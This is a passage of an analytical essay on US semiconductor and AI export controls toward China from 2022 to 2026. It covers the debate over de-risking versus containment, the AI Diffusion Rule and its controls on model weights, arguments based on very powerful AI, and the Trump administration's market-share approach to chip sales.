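Sullivan said at a January 2024 event, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, that the controls were "not about holding anybody back". He defined de-risking as investing in American industry, diversifying supply chains, and keeping American technology from undermining the security of the United States and its allies. He said American officials had told their Chinese counterparts in 2023 meetings that they were not trying to undermine China's prosperity.

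That October he explained how the administration chose what to control. According to Sullivan's *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), officials asked at least four things:

- which sensitive technologies were, or would become, foundational to national security
- where the United States was ahead and rivals would try hardest to catch up, and where it was behind and vulnerable
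- whether rivals could quickly find substitutes
- how large a coalition would support the control

These are sensible questions, but none of them concerns China's conduct. The one about rivals catching up would steer officials toward technologies in which the United States leads, whether or not their main danger is military. In the same speech, Sullivan cited the US lead over China in economic output, which had more than doubled since President Biden took office, as a sign of American strength. He did not credit the controls for this, but a suspicious listener in Beijing could easily have connected the two.

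### How Beijing and some Americans read the policy

Chinese officials rejected the security explanation from the start. On October 8, 2022, the day after the first rules appeared, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of using export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies", according to an Associated Press story in The Independent. The day after Yellen's speech, when a reporter asked about planned limits on American investment in Chinese technology, Mao's colleague Wang Wenbin replied that Washington's true intention was to take away China's "right to development" and preserve American supremacy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on April 21, 2023*).

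De-risking had a warmer reception at first. Von der Leyen soon visited Beijing with French President Emmanuel Macron, and French companies signed large deals there. CSIS's *Beijing’s Emerging Assessment of De-risking* describes how this optimism faded over the summer, when the G7 group of rich democracies endorsed de-risking and Biden announced the investment limits. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences concluded that the real objective was still "de-Chinaization".

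In Berlin that May, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned Europeans against decoupling "in the name of 'de-risking'". He cited an Austrian estimate that decoupling would cost Germany 2% of its economic output a year (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qin Gang*, 2023). That estimate is for a break with China, which von der Leyen had already ruled out, so it is a poor guide to the cost of restricting a few machines.

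Xi repeated the charge to Biden in person in November 2023, saying that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). In the same account, Biden assured Xi that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress that development. ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Biden presented the technology measures as necessary for security and said they would continue, while Xi did not accept that they were about American security. After the United States widened the controls in December 2024, China's commerce ministry accused it of "saying one thing and doing another", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures*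 (2024).

China wanted European and Asian companies to keep selling to it, so it had reason to call the controls economic aggression whatever their purpose. In these statements its officials did not address military-civil fusion, the main American reason for restricting civilian buyers, or object to economic leverage in principle. Von der Leyen quoted Xi as having said some years earlier that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, as a "countermeasure and deterrent".

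But Gregory Allen of CSIS, a prominent American analyst who supported the controls, agreed with part of the Chinese reading. In October 2022 he described a new policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". He thought officials had designed the rules to put about 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations out of business and to shut down the most advanced production lines of the chipmaker SMIC and the memory company YMTC. He meant this largely as praise, calling the policy "astutely targeted". He also wrote that it was not decoupling, at least not yet, and that Washington was not trying to cause a recession in China.

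Allen described an attempt to cripple particular Chinese industries but not the whole economy. Sullivan and Yellen mostly denied wanting to harm China's economy, which did not address Allen's narrower claim. Chinese officials treated an attack on advanced chipmaking as an attack on the country's development.

### A test based on how the controls work

Speeches are weak evidence on this question because officials on both sides had reasons to choose their words carefully. The design of the controls is better evidence, and the table lists what one would expect to find under each aim.

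| Question | De-risking | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| How broad is the range of goods? | Goods with a serious military use | Goods that matter to the economy in general |
| How do the rules treat civilian buyers? | They can buy, unless officials cannot tell them apart from military buyers | They are targets in their own right |
| Could China do anything to get the controls lifted? | Yes, by reducing the danger | No |
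| Is slower growth a side effect or a goal? | A side effect that officials try to limit | A goal |

Allen noted that the 2022 limits on AI chips applied to a small part of the chip market and left China free to buy powerful game-console processors, which lack the fast connections needed to link many chips together.

The rules treated civilian buyers much more harshly, since a Chinese online retailer and an American company running a data centre in China both faced the same barrier as the Chinese army. The restriction on American companies gives some support to the security explanation, because a rule meant only to hold back Chinese competitors could have exempted them. But an exempt American data centre could have rented its chips to those competitors.

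Officials never said what China could do to regain access. Sullivan said in January 2024 that decades of American efforts to change China had failed, and that the competition would not resolve in a "neat and decisive end state". This is weaker evidence of containment than it seems, because a country may refuse to arm a rival for as long as the rivalry lasts without wanting the rival to be poor. The evidence would be stronger if the military danger clearly fell and Washington still refused to ease the controls.

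Growth is the hardest part of the test for AI chips. The strongest military argument for the controls is that slowing China's AI companies slows its military. On that argument, the controls work by slowing the AI industry, so that slowdown cannot be a side effect, although slower growth in the rest of the economy could be one.

The evidence for containment is stronger for the controls on chipmaking tools. These controls reached factories making memory for ordinary consumer goods, including those of YMTC, which Apple had been considering as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. Chinese factories that already made chips above the American limits also lost access to widely used inspection and measurement equipment. Allen thought that without American parts, Chinese toolmakers would have to reproduce seven decades of American progress from scratch.

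A security official could explain the coverage of civilian factories by saying that a factory able to make advanced chips can supply the military for years, and that no outsider can see where each chip goes, but this does not make the damage to those factories accidental. Foreign-owned factories in China also needed licences, but BIS did not apply a presumption of denial to them, a concession that Allen thought would help win over South Korea. Two factories in China could face different rules for similar equipment because one had a Korean owner. Washington may have trusted Korean companies to keep their methods from the Chinese military, or it may have wanted to protect an ally's profits. In either case, the rules targeted advanced chipmaking under Chinese ownership, and its decline was a goal.

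As with AI chips, officials offered China no way to regain access by changing its conduct.

The United States left China largely free to make and buy older chips. China's share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had grown from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021, and most of its own factories made older chips. Allen warned that China might now try to use these chips to gain leverage over other countries.

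Washington did not impose a broad ban on selling ordinary chips to China, and this is the best evidence against a general policy of containment. A government trying to contain China's economy would have had good reason to restrict these chips, since shortages of even simple ones had recently caused severe economic damage around the world. The evidence is not conclusive, because many countries make older chips and an American ban might have failed.

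An important exception was that Chinese organisations on the Entity List could no longer have foreign factories make any kind of chip for them. This restriction depended on the buyer, so it was closer to traditional controls on military suppliers, even though Allen expected it to ruin the companies.

### Why intent and effect can diverge

At the January 2024 event, Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser to President George W. Bush, asked Sullivan whether the United States had been candid enough with China that some US security measures would harm growth in both countries. Sullivan did not dispute the harm. He said his team had told Chinese officials in advance what it was doing and why, and that China's own security measures had long hurt American workers and businesses.

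Both men could be right, because officials may foresee an effect without wanting it. One way to find out what they want is to ask what they would do if they could avoid the effect. Suppose BIS could choose between two rules that would keep the same number of AI chips from the Chinese military, but only one would let Chinese hospitals and retailers keep buying them. An official interested only in de-risking would choose that rule, while one who wanted containment would choose the rule that cut off civilians too.

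With dual-use technology, officials may not be able to restrict military buyers alone. Allen gives the example of Intel's Xeon processors, which the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling to China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015. Civilian buyers could still get them, and the university obtained the banned chips through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. If officials believe that every attempt to separate the buyers will fail in this way, they will write the same countrywide rule whether they want to weaken the military or the economy, so an observer cannot infer their aim from the rule alone.

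The controls' economic effect can also grow without any change in American intentions. Sullivan told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials would apply the same standards to newer technology. As more Chinese businesses come to depend on AI, a fixed limit on the chips they can buy affects a larger share of the economy. A control that mainly inconvenienced a few Chinese internet companies in 2022 could eventually hold back banks, hospitals and factories.

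Officials may also have had different intentions. BIS gave military and human rights reasons in its October 2022 rule. At a public briefing six days later, BIS said the controls reflected Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Yellen's assurances may have accurately described her own department's view but not everyone's.

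### What allied governments said they wanted

Washington's choice of words mattered to allies because Washington needed their help. A law firm's analysis, JD Supra's *The Netherlands Joins the U.S*, suggests that the American measures might have set China's chip industry back by a decade, but that China might have recovered within a couple of years with Dutch and Japanese help.

American allies had reasons to hesitate over joining the controls. In *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (2022), Joseph Vaughan and Justin Feng, then graduate students at Johns Hopkins, compared the situation with that of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. China was far more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union had been, and many allies saw it as less of a direct threat. Vaughan and Feng doubted that these governments would agree to controls broad enough to slow China's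 technological development.

The Dutch government announced its own controls in March 2023, in trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher's *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures* (2023). Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment* lists three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. The Dutch were more open than Yellen about wanting to protect an industrial advantage. When the government published the detailed rules, which took effect that September, Schreinemacher said it had acted "on national security grounds", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

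The Dutch controls were also narrow. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a layer of water, and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. This suited the stated aims, because the Netherlands needs ASML to stay profitable if it wants to keep its leading position in lithography.

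Japan said less publicly. In February, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that the trade ministry had made no official announcement, although the press had already reported a deal with Washington. When the ministry announced controls on 23 types of equipment at the end of March, it did not name China as the target. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan wanted to prevent military use of its technology and had no particular country in mind.

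European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted a "clear line" on whether exports of sensitive technology served Europe's own security interests where military use or human rights abuses were possible. She did not call for the largest possible lead over China. The Commission could propose a common approach, but national governments decided on export licences, so the Dutch position mattered more in practice.

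Sullivan said in April 2023 that allies had followed the United States "consistent with their own security concerns". If Washington had openly sought to slow China's economy, Dutch and Japanese ministers would have had to defend that aim to their parliaments and to a Chinese government that could retaliate against their companies.

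## 2024 to January 2025: keeping the most powerful AI in American and allied hands

By October 2023, BIS was presenting frontier models as the main reason for controlling chips, but it still controlled only chips and the means of making them. During 2024, White House officials began to treat the models themselves as something to keep from rivals. They had to decide where companies could train the most powerful models and who could hold copies, even in countries that were not rivals.

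### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden set out this priority on October 24, 2024, in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI development now depended heavily on computing power, so the United States had to keep designing the best AI chips and building the most advanced data centres. He argued that giving up the lead would harm American security and weaken safety and democratic norms worldwide. He also warned that foreign governments would try to obtain "critical technical artifacts", items that make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful AI system. The clearest example is a finished model's parameters, or weights.

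Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day to officers at the National War College. In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that the experts he consulted disagreed profoundly. Some thought AI would keep improving exponentially and transform the world within the decade, while others thought progress had stalled or soon would. He concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. His argument requires only that the chance of very powerful AI be too large to ignore.

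Sullivan now described the chip controls as a way to deny rivals the chips they needed "to train and use frontier AI systems with national security implications". He also announced a forthcoming worldwide policy that would manage exports of the chips needed for frontier models but give other countries broad access to less advanced computing power.

### Where the largest clusters could go

BIS issued that policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it gave largely the same military, cyber and human rights reasons as in December 2024. But the rule also had a geographical aim. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries.

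Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import AI chips almost freely. A large American cloud company could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world, provided it kept at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and at least three quarters there and in the allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million chips could therefore have installed up to 250,000 outside the United States and these allies, including up to 70,000 in India.

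Those other countries also had their own allowances. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide, puts each country's basic limit at a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Local data-centre companies that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance, whose size BIS set about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to require. In effect, BIS revived the sliding scale for countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries, while China remained under a frozen limit.

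The allowances were large enough to train a powerful model. BIS set its threshold for advanced models at 10²⁶ training operations. A country's whole basic allowance, 50,000 H100s, would reach that total in about 58 days at 40% of theoretical peak, if a single developer had all the chips. A buyer relying only on the annual exemption for small orders, about 1,700 H100s, would need nearly five years with one year's purchases. The rule thus let countries outside the allied group train models comparable to the recent best, while keeping the very largest clusters in the United States and allied countries.

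### Why BIS controlled model weights

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but the resulting weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. A thief who copied them would have the model without needing the chips. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS considered evasion through foreign subsidiaries even more dangerous for weights than for chips, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly.

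The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose weights developers keep private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. American and allied companies could still store such weights in most countries under strict security. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) told cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they were training.

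The control exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one. This was practical because published weights cannot be recalled. But the exemption fits the goal of keeping a lead better than the goal of preventing dangerous uses. If a developer had published a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, BIS would have stopped controlling the weights of every weaker closed model, including any that could give similar help.

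### The argument from very powerful AI

The case for such elaborate rules is strongest if AI is about to become far more powerful. It runs as follows:

1. AI may soon speed up its own development or give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. If it does, a lead of a year or two at that moment could matter greatly.
3. Building such AI takes huge numbers of chips, which governments can count and withhold more easily than talent or ideas.
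4. Chip controls therefore delay rivals and give the United States time.

A year's lead normally matters less as a technology matures, but it could matter more if AI did much of the research on its successors. If a rival stayed 12 months behind while the pace of progress doubled every year, the gap would equal one year of progress at the original pace in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The AI systems doing this research would also run on chips, so compute would help determine how many of them each country had.

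Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, traces his confidence in compute to research on scaling laws between 2018 and 2020, which showed that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system, as the best evidence so far of AI improving AI. He said it had found a 23% better way to multiply matrices, the main operation in training. A 23% saving across a whole training run would equal about three months of growth in compute at the pace of late 2022. One such gain would not produce a decisive lead, so the argument for one depends on many gains that make further gains easier.

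Tarun Chhabra, the former National Security Council official, made the most direct case for a wide American lead in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. By then he ran national security policy at Anthropic, an American AI developer. He said the United States "shouldn't try to make this a close race". He expected transformative capabilities within three years, and thought even a 60% or 70% chance of them had large consequences for strategy.

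Chhabra and Buchanan disagree somewhat about how much such expectations motivated the original controls. Buchanan says the 2022 policy made sense without assuming anything about human-level AI, because nuclear weapons design and code-breaking were reason enough. Chhabra says language models were already a big focus, but officials found nuclear modelling the easiest use to explain. He adds that weapons designers did not need enough chips for export controls to really affect them. If he is right, the military reasons BIS published in October 2022 were true but not the strongest motive for at least some of the policy's designers.

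In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an August 2025 interview, Sullivan called transformative AI within a couple of years a distinct possibility, but not inevitable even by 2030. The Diffusion Rule did not depend on the shortest forecasts, since its premise, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), was that greater scale would probably bring major breakthroughs within a decade.

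### What the extra time was for

Buchanan thinks a lead in compute is worthless if the United States wastes it. He told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of the policy is that "it buys us time", and he wanted American agencies to use that time to adopt AI for defence and intelligence. As a warning, he cited the tank, which Britain and France developed during the First World War but Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second. Sullivan made a similar point in 2024, saying that a country with the best models could still lose to one that deployed its models faster.

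Safety was a smaller and less settled part of the plan. Biden wrote that American leadership would help like-minded countries and companies reduce accidents and misuse, and he assigned the government's AI Safety Institute to run voluntary tests of frontier models. A large lead could make such work easier, since a developer two years ahead risks less by taking two months for safety tests than one only a month ahead. But the chip controls did not require anyone to use the lead for safety, and they did nothing to slow competition among American companies. Sullivan presented safety as a way to move faster, comparing it to early railway standards, which let trains run at higher speeds because operators trusted them.

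Sullivan said he took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously but found the question too "imponderable" for now and preferred to work on nearer dangers such as cyber attacks. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, admired this caution but thought it left a gap, because conventional foreign policy has little to offer in the most extreme scenarios, where leaders' decisions might matter most.

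Sullivan also did not want to trade America's lead for a comprehensive settlement with China. He saw competition as a permanent part of the relationship that should be managed through diplomacy and guardrails. The Biden administration used access to chips as leverage over other countries, which could raise their chip allowances by signing agreements with Washington. But it sought talks with China on AI risk without offering to relax the controls in return.

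### How long a lead chips can buy

The length of the delay depends on how much more compute the leader has and how quickly everyone's compute is growing. If both sides' training compute grows at the same rate and they use equally good methods, the follower's lag is:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The table uses the range of recent estimates for how quickly the training compute of leading models doubles.

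| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if compute doubles every 6 months | Lag if compute doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 10 months |
| 5× | 14 months | 23 months |
| 10× | 20 months | 33 months |

A fivefold advantage therefore produces roughly the lead of a year or two that the argument requires. Each additional 6 to 10 months of lead requires doubling the advantage. The lead would also grow every year if China could not make or buy enough chips to match American growth.

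If a Chinese developer found a way to train equally good models with half the compute and kept it secret, China's lag would fall by one doubling time. If both sides used the method, the lag would stay the same, but both would reach each level of capability sooner. Efficiency gains are therefore a greater problem for a policy meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of China than for one meant only to stay ahead. They also weaken a fixed compute threshold for controlling model weights, since a future model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might match an older one that needed 10²⁶.

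Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson from the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Chhabra, he thought it showed the importance of maintaining or even strengthening the controls. On this view, China had excellent engineers, electricity and money, so a lack of chips was holding it back. That inference is reasonable for the next model, because skilled engineers would also get more out of any additional chips. But DeepSeek's success also suggests that good engineering can make up for some missing hardware, so a fivefold advantage in chips may give a shorter lead than the table implies.

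Anthropic and Nvidia have commercial interests on opposite sides of this debate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Chhabra said that American chips should not help those developers compete with American companies. Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic.

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan defended his refusal to sell China chips only one generation old, arguing that a large lead in compute would help sustain a lead in AI. But he conceded that the real test was whether more chips would produce a lasting AI advantage, and said that story was "yet to be fully written".

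### Short and long timelines

Chhabra accepts that China will eventually make its own advanced chips whatever the United States does. He therefore defends the controls as a way to use a hardware lead that he expects the United States to hold for several years.

Chhabra's argument depends heavily on his forecast. If transformative AI arrives within the period he forecasts, the main long-term drawback of the controls, a stronger Chinese chip industry, will come too late to affect the outcome. If it takes 20 years, China may have ample chips of its own when the lead matters most, and American companies will have given up two decades of sales.

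Very short timelines weaken the case for new controls, though. A rule adopted today cannot remove chips that Chinese companies already own, and a shortage takes time to affect the models they train. If very powerful AI were six months away, protecting American model weights from theft might matter more than further limiting chip sales. New chip controls do the most good if very powerful AI arrives after a shortage has built up but before China has replaced the missing supply.

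### Does denial provoke a race?

A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has reason to spend more, take more risks with safety and consider sabotage. Jordan Schneider raised a version of this problem with Buchanan, asking what would happen to a large American lead in data centres if they lost power or drones flew into them. Buchanan agreed that no country should stake its whole future on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he would not advise one to give up first place in AI.

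Some Americans openly wanted an AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Carnegie Endowment warned that a national monopoly on AI chips, which such a programme might require, could slow American developers by cutting them off from foreign markets and from electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway.

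Sullivan told The Wire China that the United States had shown restraint by restricting only a few technologies, and that Beijing had responded cautiously, with manageable limits on exports of the metals gallium and germanium. China may still have felt pressure to race despite this mild retaliation, because a government can avoid a trade war while investing heavily in its own chips and models. Chhabra says the first Trump administration's measures against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had already convinced Beijing that depending on the United States was too risky. Those measures were themselves restrictions, so his account partly supports the critics, although China had adopted its state-financed chip policy in 2014, before those measures.

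The evidence on safety cooperation is also mixed. In November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the chip controls, Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI risk, and experts from both governments met in Geneva the following May. China also co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. The controls evidently did not prevent discussion, but a first meeting is a modest achievement, and nobody can say whether China would have offered more without the controls.

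### The cost of a small circle of allies

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the attempt to keep cutting-edge AI within a small group of American allies a "strategy of control". The Diffusion Rule was a compromise between that strategy and the wish to sell American technology widely, but it still left out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, among other friendly countries. India and Israel complained. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to admit more partners and tell the rest that they could earn a place, though not necessarily on what terms.

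Such resentment could undermine the lead. Japan and the Netherlands were in the favoured group, but the Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington restricted them too, they might stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment. Countries that could not rely on American chips would also have a reason to help China make more of its own.

In April, CNAS (2025) backed the rule's central security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. It also urged officials not to write rules more complex than they could enforce. In May, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

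A more basic objection is that having the most capable model may not decide the contest. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argues that long-term power will go to the country whose AI systems businesses and governments adopt most widely. Buchanan and Chhabra partly agree, since both count worldwide adoption as a separate race. They differ from Kennedy over how much it matters to have the most capable models, which depends largely on whether AI keeps improving gradually or reaches a point where a short lead becomes decisive.

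## 2025: dominance through market share for American technology

In 2025 the Trump administration began to judge its chip policy by how much of the world used American technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that if American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years, "that's winning", MeriTalk reported. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that if Huawei had 80% instead, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

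Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, as saying of the race that "the metric is market share". He meant the share held by the whole American technology stack, including the chips, models and applications that foreign users adopt together. Failing to sell a chip works against this aim, whereas selling one to China worked against Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

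### From the January order to the return of the H20

On January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave White House advisers 180 days to write a plan. The order mostly dealt with undoing Biden's domestic AI policies. None of it concerned chips, exports or China, so "dominance" could still have meant the best models, the most computing power or the largest sales.

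The first big decision on chips restricted sales further. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

A month later, officials moved to loosen controls on the rest of the world. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that Biden's worldwide licensing system would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran the bureau, promised to pursue an "inclusive strategy" with trusted countries while keeping the technology from adversaries. Sacks objected that Biden's officials had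 treated diffusion as "a dirty word", even though technology companies win by spreading their products.

The bureau also issued three pieces of guidance that day. One warned companies about the risks of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. Another warned them about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which meant Washington was now trying to limit Huawei's sales as well as its supplies.

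In mid-July the government reversed its April decision. Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant H20 licences, and on July 15 two officials explained why on CNBC. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips, but he wanted to sell enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In the longer quotation that Quartz published, he added that China was "more than capable of building their own", so the United States had to stay one step ahead of what China could build. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

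Lutnick gave a different reason in the same interview, linking the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which China supplies, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). A financial motive appeared too in August. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government expected 15% of the company's H20 revenue but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). That share would be $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected to lose.

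These reasons lead to different policies. An official who wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips should keep selling as long as those developers might switch to other chips. An official who traded the chips for magnets could stop selling once the magnets arrived, or threaten to. The H20 reversal therefore shows that market share was one of the administration's aims, but not that it was the deciding one.

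### Sell to allies, deny adversaries

On July 23, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. In it, his advisers called for exporting the full American AI stack to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". They argued that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals.

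One page later, America's AI Action Plan called for denying adversaries access to advanced computing because it enables both economic growth and new military capabilities. The plan described this as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommended chip features that verify location, closer monitoring of countries through which buyers might divert chips, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If allies sold China what American companies could not, the plan said, Washington should respond with tools such as the foreign direct product rule and tariffs.

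The two instructions are compatible if the government sells to allies and refuses to sell to adversaries. But the H20 decision, made about a week earlier, fits neither. Defending it requires the further claim that selling second-rate chips to an adversary also strengthens the American position. Lutnick and Sacks argued this on television, but the White House did not put it in the plan.

Trump signed an order the same day to carry out the export half. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies must name their target countries, explain who would own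 and run the data centres, and comply with export controls. They must also describe how much of the hardware comes from American factories, but the order sets no minimum, so chips made in Taiwan qualify.

In return, the government offers the chosen projects priority access to loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could receive, whereas Trump's order could help those countries pay for them. CNAS (2025) described the change as a move from restricting American technology abroad to actively promoting it.

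### The argument in four premises

Neither the officials nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together like this:

1. Developers tend to stay with the chips and software they have learned to use.
2. Sales abroad pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
3. When American companies cannot sell, their customers buy from Huawei, which uses the money and experience to improve.
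4. The country whose technology the world uses sets the standards and gains economic and military power.

It follows that the United States should sell as widely as security allows. The more ambitious version includes selling to China.

Huang made his fullest case for selling to China on an earnings call on May 28, while the H20 ban was in force. In the text SemiWiki published, he said China's AI "moves on with or without US chips" and the open question was "whether one of the world's largest AI markets will run on American platforms". He argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad. He also said Washington's assumption that China could not make AI chips was now "clearly wrong" (Fortune, 2025).

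Huang had a large stake in the answer. China accounted for 12.5% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*. His premises are therefore worth checking against the figures, which support some much better than others.

### Do developers stay with Nvidia?

Programmers stay with Nvidia largely because of CUDA, its system for programming its chips, which includes ready-made routines for common calculations. A developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to replace those routines with Huawei's versions, find the new errors and tune the program again for speed. Many developers write in a more general framework such as PyTorch, which can run the same code on different companies' chips, so much of their code needs little rewriting. Code that engineers have tuned by hand takes the most work to move, especially code for training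 runs across thousands of chips.

In the best-known attempt to switch, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips at the Chinese government's insistence and failed because of persistent technical problems. The Financial Times reported the failure, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited the report in an August letter to Lutnick. The committee blamed the low quality of the chips, so the failure may reflect Huawei's hardware as much as habits formed on CUDA.

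According to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), Chinese suppliers had more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, while Nvidia still led in training frontier models. This complicates the case for selling the H20, because the chip is best at running finished models, which is probably the work that customers can move to Huawei most easily.

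Estimates of the two companies' shares of the Chinese market show a steep decline for Nvidia:

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein, a brokerage |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC, a market research company |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | 8% | 50% | Bernstein |

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives Huang's and Bernstein's figures. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's. The analysts may have counted different things, so the rows do not form a single trend. Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia already looks too low, unless Nvidia's sales collapsed in the second half of the year or Bernstein measured something other than units.

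IDC's shares are also hard to interpret because they count chips regardless of computing power. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the B200, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, compared with 15,832 for an H200 and roughly 12,000 for Huawei's 910C. If Huawei shipped only 910Cs, Nvidia's 678,000 chips could have provided from about a quarter (if all were H20s) to one and a half times (if all were H200s) the computing power of Huawei's chips.

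Still, Nvidia lost most of a market in which nearly every developer had learned its software. This is weak evidence against the first premise, because Washington blocked many sales and Beijing discouraged others, so customers did not choose freely. But the decline shows that governments can override developers' habits within a few years, and Lutnick's plan depended on Beijing not doing so.

### Research money

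The second premise is true in general but matters less for Nvidia than Huang has warned. In the quarter when the H20 ban began, the company's revenue was $44.1 billion, up 69% from a year earlier. Without any Chinese revenue, it would still have grown by about 48%. If Nvidia spent a constant share of revenue on research, losing all Chinese revenue would have cut the research budget by an eighth, while that budget was growing much faster than that.

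Losing the Chinese market, which Huang valued at $50 billion, could hurt Nvidia more later if American and European companies stopped building so many data centres. A smaller American chip company with a larger share of its sales in China would be hurt sooner.

### Huawei's output

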